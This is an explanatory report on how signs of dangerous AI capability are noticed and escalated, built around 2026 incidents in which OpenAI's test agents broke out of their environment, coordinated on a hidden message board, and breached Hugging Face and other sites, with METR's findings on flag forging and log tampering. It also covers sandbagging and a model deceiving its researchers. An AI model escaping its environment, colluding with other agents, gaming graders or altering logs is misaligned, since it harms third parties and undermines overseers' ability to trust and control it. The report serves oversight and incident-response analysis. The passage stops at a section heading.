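# Who would first see signs of dangerous AI capability, and would they report them?

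## What counts as a sign of dangerous capability, and what must happen before a decision-maker hears of it?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their models write software and can work for hours or days without supervision. Some of the same skills are dangerous capabilities, meaning that they could contribute to severe harm. A model might, for instance, find and exploit flaws in other people's software or help someone make a biological weapon. Governments and developers want to learn of these capabilities early, while they can still restrict the model or prepare a defence.

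A sign is an observation that suggests a model has a dangerous capability or is acting outside its limits, whether or not harm has followed. Nobody has an overview of all such signs. The first to notice one may be an employee reading logs, an outside evaluator testing the model with the developer's permission, an independent researcher, or a bounty hunter who earns money by reporting flaws. It may also be the abuse team (the staff who look for harmful use of a company's products), a cloud provider, an insurer, or the victim of an attack. Whether the sign then reaches anyone with the power to act depends at least as much on contracts, laws and incentives as on technology.

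### Test results, escapes, misuse and harm

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition of capability from philosophy, in which a system can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. Performance, which is what the system does on a given occasion, can differ from capability, so a model may have an ability that nobody has yet got it to show.

Developers partly decide which abilities count as dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. If a model reaches "High", the company must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", the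 company needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

People often run together four different things when they talk about danger from a model.

A **test result** is evidence of what a model can do, even if nothing has gone wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that its then-unreleased model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

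A **model acting outside its limits** is evidence about behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got round the restrictions on its working environment and published results it was instructed to post only on an internal channel. The incident counts as a sign even though the harm was close to nil, since the model had only put a useful training trick on a public website.

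In **customer misuse**, the model does what a malicious user asks. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to do 80–90% of the work in a hacking campaign. Anthropic closed the accounts and told the targets and the authorities. It blamed the Chinese government, which denied involvement.

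**Actual harm** can occur without a malicious user. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst case, the model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's production data.

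The harm a model has caused is a poor measure of its capability. The Claude models in those exercises used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, which are little evidence of the most a model can do. The Astra result did concern that upper limit, but it had hurt nobody. This is why *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) recommends that governments collect reports of capabilities as well as reports of incidents, which can only be made after something has happened.

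### Who can see a model, from training to download

Different people can observe a model at different stages of its life. During training, the developer's staff follow its scores and try out early versions. During internal testing, red-teamers try to make the model behave dangerously, and outside evaluators sometimes test it too. The next stage is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. By then, the model is doing real work for the developer.

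A limited release lets a few more people see what a model can do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partner companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to the announcement quoted in a critical blog post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*. A public release lets far more people test a model, but only with its safeguards in place. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). In the publicly sold Fable 5, filters detect requests for exploits and pass them to Opus 4.8, so a customer who tests Fable 5 for hacking skill is roughly measuring the skill of Opus 4.8.

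Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. Outsiders can then examine the whole model and remove its safeguards, while the developer no longer sees what people do with it. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that if a dangerous model's weights get out and it is small enough to run on unmonitored computers, stopping its use could become effectively impossible. Capabilities that first appear in closed models soon reach downloadable ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, measured on an index of general ability rather than of any particular danger.

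The table gives each observer's usual position. Contracts and invitations make exceptions.

| Observer | Training | Internal testing | Internal deployment | Limited release | Public release | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Scores, early versions | Full view | Full view, if someone reads the logs | Full view | Full view of the company's own services | Lose sight of use elsewhere |
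| Outside evaluators | Nothing | What the developer invites them to test | Rarely anything | What the developer grants | Gain at least a user's access | Gain the whole model |
| Independent researchers, bounty hunters | Nothing | Nothing, unless invited | Nothing | Nothing, unless among the recipients | Gain access, behind safeguards | Gain the whole model |
| Abuse team | No customers to watch | No customers to watch | Staff use, if the company monitors it | Gains a few customers | Gains its widest view | Loses copies run elsewhere |
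| Cloud providers | Computing load | Computing load | Computing load | Load, little of the content | Load, little of the content | Gain new renters, rarely their purpose |
| Insurers | What the client states | What the client states | What the client states | What the client states | Gain claims after harm | Gain claims after harm |
| Victims | Nothing | An escaped test, if they notice it | A straying model, if they notice it | Attacks, if they notice them | More attacks | Attacks with no developer watching |
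| Government officials | What the developer reports | Results, or their own tests by agreement | Summaries, where law requires them | Access, if among the recipients | Gain public evidence | Gain the whole model |

### Why the strongest models are first seen inside the developer

The columns before limited release are nearly empty for everyone outside the company, and the strongest models are at those stages. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Part of this delay is for safety testing, which few people would want to shorten.

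Some models are never released. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported on an Anthropic model that appeared to be stronger than anything the company sold. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains.

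Commercial incentives may push companies further toward keeping their best models internal. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with researchers about models able to do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on release, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. A company that keeps its best model internal can use it to speed up its own research, and can sell weaker versions without letting rivals copy the original. Interviewees also said that the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities work against secrecy. Twenty people's expectations are weak evidence about the future, but Model 2 shows that the practice they described already exists.

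Once a product is on sale, outsiders can learn about it without its maker's cooperation, because users complain, journalists test it and competitors take it apart. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces no such evidence, and that information leaves the company only when the company allows it. The internal version may also be more dangerous, since staff often work with "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. California law requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found that it does not specify what a developer must disclose about the models themselves. In the worst case Barnett describes, a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows that it exists.

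The one substantial exception has been METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. Each company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it.

### Four links between a sign and a decision

For a sign to do any good, someone has to see it, recognise what it means and report it, and the report has to reach a person who can act while acting still helps. That person might be an executive, an official or the owner of the software under attack. (Kraprayoon and colleagues' proposal has names for these roles: finders, coordinators and defenders.)

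A developer can hold evidence of a dangerous capability for months without recognising it. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates from April 2026, and the transcripts recorded what the model did. Anthropic recognised none of the incidents until late July, when it searched 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found all three within two days and wrote to the victims three days later. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and PyPI's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. PyPI had therefore detected part of the evidence, but a malicious package does not show that an AI model wrote it during a test.

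Some invented numbers show how the links combine. They are an illustration and not an estimate. Say an observer has a 90% chance of seeing a sign, a 50% chance of recognising it having seen it, a 40% chance of reporting it having recognised it, and a 70% chance that the report reaches someone able to act in time. Then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.126,

or about 13%. No single link looks hopeless, and yet seven signs in eight go nowhere. Perfect eyesight would barely help: raising the first figure from 0.9 to 1 lifts the total to 14%. Doubling the chance of a report, from 0.4 to 0.8, doubles the total to 25%.

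More observers help too, provided they are independent. With three, the chance that all fail is 0.874 cubed, or 67%, which leaves a 33% chance that at least one gets a warning to a decision-maker. If all three work under the same confidentiality contract, which either silences everyone (60%) or no one (40%), that chance falls to 27%. If they also share the same logs, assumptions and route to the top, it falls towards the 13% chance with one observer, so the second and third add almost nothing.

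A report can reach a decision-maker and still have no effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three ways an evaluation can fail: the capability goes undetected, people misunderstand its significance, or other priorities override an accurate result. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

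### A test finds only what it looks for

The 90% figure for seeing is too high for most observers. Bova, Di Stefano and Han explain why in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which presents a mathematical model of testing. They place all dangers on one scale from mild to severe, and assume that a test can miss an ability but never report one that is absent. The evaluator's estimate is the most severe danger that any test has detected, so it is a lower bound on the AI model's true level of danger.

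How far short depends on what they call test sensitivity, the rate *r* at which tests aimed at a given level of danger detect it. Suppose a developer has set a threshold, and a model has passed it. The probability that the tests show nothing above the threshold is

P(miss) = exp(−A),

where A is the area under *r* between the threshold and the model's true level. Where nobody has built tests, *r* is zero and that stretch of the scale adds nothing to A, however good the tests are elsewhere.

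The paper's illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. A modest testing programme with the same sensitivity throughout (about 0.5 per unit of danger) has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether, even once models have reached the top of the scale. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 beyond level 6, perhaps because the evaluators ran out of money for harder tests, A falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. If the threshold lies in the thinly tested region, that chance can exceed 80%. Putting all the effort into the severe end doesn't solve the problem, because the evaluators then can't see models approaching the threshold and the crossing takes them by surprise.

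The numbers are made up, and Bova and colleagues concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that real test results are hard to translate into sensitivities. The model is best read as an explanation of where blind spots come from. They list competition as one cause, because it shortens the time for building difficult tests. Another cause they list arises at the second link of the chain, when staff under a tight deadline dismiss the first warnings as false positives and put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

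Later work has mostly strengthened this conclusion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability, and that unexpected ones are often discovered after deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that test results are lower bounds, since the worst behaviour testers find typically understates the worst a model could do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies models that hide their abilities during tests, which makes the danger look smaller still.

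*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that unless a model cooperates, tests of its behaviour set no upper limit on what it can do, since a capable model can reproduce exactly the behaviour of one that lacks the ability. Pushing an uncooperative model harder does not help, although a more discerning evaluator can. This result conflicts with the hopeful side of the 2024 theory, in which spending more on tests reliably makes them more sensitive. When a model hides its ability, more tests of the same kind may not add any sensitivity.

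Tests can miss signs of dangerous capability even when nothing is deliberately concealed. According to Axios, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report expressed less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. In the terms of the 2024 theory, the model's capability was above the tested range. By contrast, pre-deployment tests of OpenAI's long-running model missed failures that staff then encountered in ordinary use.

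Searching old records has the same limit as testing. Anthropic searched old records for models that had reached the internet from sealed environments and found three such incidents. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered whether it could affirm that there were no others.

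## Who noticed first when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's staff were the first to notice its agents misbehaving, more than six weeks before the attack, but Hugging Face discovered the attack first. In between, several people at OpenAI saw parts of what was happening, and the tests continued.

ExploitGym tests how well a model can exploit software flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and on a research prototype it never meant to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working through a task on its own, and meant them to have no contact with one another or with the internet. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, taking credentials, private data and source code.

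Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's side comes from the technical report it published on 26 August. What OpenAI admits there is probably reliable, since it embarrasses the company, but it is harder to judge what OpenAI left out.

### Six weeks of warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agents installed software from a shared internal package store. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store served as a message board.

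Around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in began, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI's report leaves out which team it was and whether the team told anyone. Either the team saw little significance in what it had seen, or word of it went no further.

The next warning came on 27 June, 14 days before the break-in, when a security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. The people looking at the problem had most of the facts by then, but they did not treat what the agents were doing as dangerous, and the decision stayed at their level.

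Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the package store and it went down. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board.

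OpenAI responded quickly in July, but it treated the incident as a compromised server. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed, or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. But the company's own responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Reporting was the link that most clearly failed, out of the four between a sign and a decision. If the leaders had known that agents had been leaving each other notes since May, they might have doubted that repairing the server was enough.

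Stopping the runs in May might have changed the prototype that led the attack, as well as its environment. OpenAI trained this prototype while the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. The company later reviewed its training records and found that agents had earned rewards for probing their surroundings and using tools they were not supposed to use, which made such behaviour more likely.

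The people involved are easy to judge too harshly, because a note asking for a missing file looks trivial and large training runs produce a lot of odd behaviour. The June decision is harder to excuse, because by then the agents were scanning a network during a test of hacking ability.

### Hugging Face catches the intrusion

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security data, connected several signals and flagged the compromise. Hugging Face removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, reported the incident to law enforcement and published its account on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The break-in had begun on a Saturday, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious signal would page someone within minutes on any day of the week,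 which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face then had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own machines. It finished the job in hours and says this would usually take days. A victim with less expertise might not have found an alternative after the commercial models refused.

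The victim of an attack is well placed to notice it but will find it harder to tell where it came from. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose system it was. Its disclosure mentions two possibilities, a jailbroken commercial model or a downloadable model without restrictions. It does not mention the true explanation, which was that the system had escaped from a developer's test.

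On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had connected the attack to the company's own agents, although a public description of a swarm of AI agents attacking Hugging Face was available by then. OpenAI had also dealt with two security alerts about its own agents in three weeks, and its ExploitGym runs were still going.

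The alert that finally led OpenAI to discover its role came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face's. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store, so each company held evidence that the other needed.

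OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion seven days after it ended and nine days after it began. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. OpenAI would probably have made the link even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, since neither the alert nor the stored credentials depended on Hugging Face's disclosure. But Hugging Face would then have learned of the break-in from OpenAI, about a week after it ended.

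The earlier warnings took longer to become public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave new details of the attack in an invited talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, rather than in the written report that is usual after a security incident. OpenAI published its technical report three weeks later, conceding that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face had published a more technical post-mortem four weeks before OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's leaves out the prompt the company gave the agents.

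### What METR found about scale and motive

OpenAI also invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

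METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible because the flaw that an agent had to exploit could not be exploited. To pass a task, an agent has to produce a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without doing the work, but they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

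Staff did not recognise the early signs partly because the behaviour grew out of cheating on tests, which is common in AI models and usually harmless. A responder looking for a conventional attacker would have found some of the usual methods but none of the usual motives, since there was no malicious user and no stolen product to sell.

Every inside observer depends on logs of what the agents did, and METR also found that the agents tried to alter these logs. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR saw were small. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if the two organisations mean different things by tampering.

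METR acknowledges weaknesses in its investigation. It delegated much of the reading to AI agents it describes as "often-unreliable" because there was so much material. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

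Others questioned the investigators' independence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who said the investigators' access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that they wanted to stay on good terms with the company. Policy researcher Peter Wildeford said OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

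The main weakness of METR's review on the question of who noticed first is its scope. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned fixes, and almost every transcript METR read dates from 7 July or later. METR therefore could not check what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, so that part relies on OpenAI's own account.

### OpenAI's new rules for escalation

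OpenAI's technical report describes changes to the company's internal warning system. Automated monitors now read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) during training and testing of its leading models. Before the attack, such monitoring had focused on staff's use of models for coding. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags something. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building an automatic shutdown for tests if nobody answers.

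The rule about pausing seems the most valuable of these. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a run stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false, so an employee who only half understands what is happening can still do the right thing.

OpenAI is also changing what counts as an incident. It says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing safety and security categories, which may be why reports of a message board passed between several people without reaching the right ones. It is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The new protocol will also set out which teams must take part in a response and who may decide to stop a run, isolate a system or notify outsiders.

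OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company could only test this with hindsight, and even if the claim is right, a day's warning is much less than the 46 days that staff had after the first sighting. The monitoring also depends on models' written reasoning being informative. Nolan reports that OpenAI's tests of its newer model Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's chain of thought reveals about possible misbehaviour.

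### The cases that came out afterwards

More incidents surfaced over the following two months. The table shows the number of days from the start of each incident until the public learned whose models were involved.

| Incident | Began | First known to notice something | Developer knew | Days until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face's monitoring | 20 July | 10 |
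| German-language wiki | 24 May | A moderator, in June | Some weeks before September | 103 |
| Australian Medicare statistics site | 18 June | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | By 12 August | 98 |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April, for the earliest | PyPI's security system, in one of the three | Late July | Roughly 100 or more, for the earliest |

A company's silence is most at issue in the wiki case. DseWiki is a mostly dormant German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Willison dates the first agent posts there to 24 May. Agents made more than 15,000 edits, using the site to swap ways of cheating on tests and getting round OpenAI's restrictions. In June the site's moderator began deleting the pages, and the agents created backups. The moderator had evidently noticed that something was wrong with the site, but this doesn't mean the moderator knew that an AI developer had lost control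 of its agents.

Outside researchers worked out in late August that OpenAI's agents had hijacked the German website. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September) reports that Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale, the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd and others had been searching the internet for agents acting without authorisation. The speed of the edits and their focus on test-like questions pointed to AI. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link with OpenAI, and the site's public logs showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode.

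Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki activity for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. It said the wiki activity did not belong in the Hugging Face report because the two were unrelated. After the story came out, Nolan writes, the company confirmed the wiki incident and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. It promised to publish its own framework within weeks.

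OpenAI's argument has some merit, because models misbehave in small ways all the time and a company that published every instance would bury the important ones. But without a standard, each company decides for itself what is important, and OpenAI had reasons to avoid another embarrassing story that summer. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had written privately to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. The European Commission received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when.

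In the Australian case, OpenAI found the incident itself but was slow to report it. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics site run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament. Nothing in its timeline suggests that Services Australia noticed the intrusion before OpenAI reported it. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old training and test runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September.

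The agency therefore learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. For about 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed it either. For the other 29, OpenAI knew but did not tell the victim. During those 29 days, on 26 August, it published its plans for improving how it escalates incidents.

The email went to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability", but also said that an OpenAI model had found the weakness and used it to read internal files, and that OpenAI had seen no evidence of access to patient-level records. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and a phone call to the right official might have removed most of that delay.

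Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. According to the blog post, four Australian government systems were involved.

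Anthropic, by contrast, wrote to the victims of its incidents within days of finding them, so the long delay came before anyone at the company had looked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

Hugging Face now looks like an unusual victim because it is an AI company with AI-assisted monitoring and detected the attack within days. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach appear to have missed their intrusions. The wiki's moderator and PyPI each dealt with a symptom. It would be unwise to rely on victims to raise the alarm, and even more unwise to rely on them to identify an AI developer's test as the cause.

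### The incidents nobody noticed

The table includes only incidents that someone eventually noticed. Incidents that nobody finds are missing from the average, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table's average. The known cases also left traces where somebody was likely to look, such as a wiki's public edit history or a developer's saved transcripts. If an agent had quietly copied data from a small firm's server and the developer had deleted the transcript, there would be little to find.

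These cases are also not independent, because the disclosures about Hugging Face prompted both Anthropic's search and the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach. Much of what the public knows about runaway agents in 2026 goes back to one weekend in July. OpenAI's prominence in the list may mean that its models behave worse than others, or only that more people looked for its incidents. These cases don't show which explanation is right.

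There is also a bias in the other direction, because no journalist writes about an employee who spots a strange note, asks a colleague about it and stops the run. News stories therefore make the steps from sign to decision look more likely to fail than they are. The stories are good evidence that a warning can fail at each step, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often it does.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Such logs could show how many signs staff caught early and how many they missed.

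The number of unnoticed incidents can be roughly estimated if two groups search for incidents separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI finds 30 websites in its records that its agents misused, volunteers find 20, and 10 sites are on both lists. The volunteers have then found a third of the sites known to OpenAI. If they also found a third of all the misused sites, there are about 60, of which 20 are on neither list. The true total would probably be higher, because both groups find conspicuous sites most easily. Volunteers are already searching, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they kept finding new sites after the wiki story broke. To make the estimate, OpenAI would also have to publish its own list.

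## What do lab employees see, and do they speak up?

Employees of frontier developers are most likely to find the incidents that outsiders miss, because the logs, test results and unreleased models are all inside the company. But most employees see only what their own job covers. In 2026 many said publicly that AI might end in catastrophe, but few described what they had seen at work that made them think so.

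### What each team sees

Training staff watch a model's scores rise and can read samples of what it does during training. They are well placed to notice a new ability or strange behavior, though they see so much strange behavior that most of it looks like bugs. Evaluation staff know best how a model compares with the company's thresholds, but only for what their tests measure. Security staff see network scans, misused credentials and crashed servers, but often don't know what task the model responsible was working on. Policy staff know which findings the company must report or has promised to report, but they usually depend on other teams to tell them about those findings.

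Alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend, look for subtler signs. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them, describes their former jobs. Korbak had investigated why the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. Balesni was among the first to notice models becoming aware that they were being tested. Neither change would have set off a security alarm. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Someone who assembles a safety case probably sees a wider range of evidence than most colleagues do, since the argument has to draw on several teams.

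The letter claims that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". Events in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack only partly support this, because the responders who found the agents' message board in June were following up a security alert. An alignment researcher might have seen sooner why secret coordination between agents mattered.

Companies divide knowledge among employees partly on purpose, because letting everyone read everything would help spies and competitors. As a result, an employee who sees a possible warning sign often can't tell whether it is serious, and may reasonably assume that a colleague who knows more has already looked into it.

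### Where an employee can take a warning

Most warnings go first to a manager. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board's Safety and Security Committee sit above the managers. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the advisory group, the committee and the Mission Advisory Council. Some employees can talk to board members and senior executives before resorting to a letter. According to the letter, Balesni discussed his work with both and kept his own managers informed.

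Warning executives may achieve little. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

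This account is third-hand, since the lawmakers were citing *The New York Times*. OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Representative Casar did not mention the warnings. If the account is right, this failure was worse than the on-call staff's decision in June to let a test continue, because the two employees had identified the monitoring gap that OpenAI closed after the attack and had told people with the power to close it sooner. In that case, only the last of the four links between a sign and a decision failed.

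Employees who take concerns to the board can also be punished for it. In 2023 the OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that the company protected its models and technical secrets too weakly against espionage, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. By his account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in 2024. Aschenbrenner was also an ally of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, so company politics may explain the dismissal just as well as the memo does.

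An anonymous reporting line gives the least protection to an employee who has seen something specific and alarming, because few colleagues are likely to have seen it too. If six people can read a set of logs, a report that quotes those logs has six possible authors. Anonymity works best for complaints that hundreds of employees could have made, such as that the company is rushing its tests.

### How internal tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

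In September 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned model launch after its own researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex.

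Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other tested how it reported its own actions. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

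This warning was easier to act on than the earlier one about monitoring. The evaluators could compare results for two models, whereas the two employees were pointing to something the company wasn't doing. The warning also came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when Congress and the press were watching and OpenAI had other products to sell. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that the company launched a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September at a fifth of Astra's price. A developer with no substitute ready would have given up much more by being equally cautious.

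It probably also helped that nobody needed courage to report the results, because testing the model before release and passing on the findings were part of somebody's job. But an employee who happens to find a problem that no test covers has to decide whether to raise it, with whom, and at what risk.

We can't tell much from one case about how often internal warnings succeed. Companies rarely announce that they have abandoned a model, so they may have made many more such decisions. They may also have sold models that did badly in the same kind of test.

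### What an employee risks by speaking

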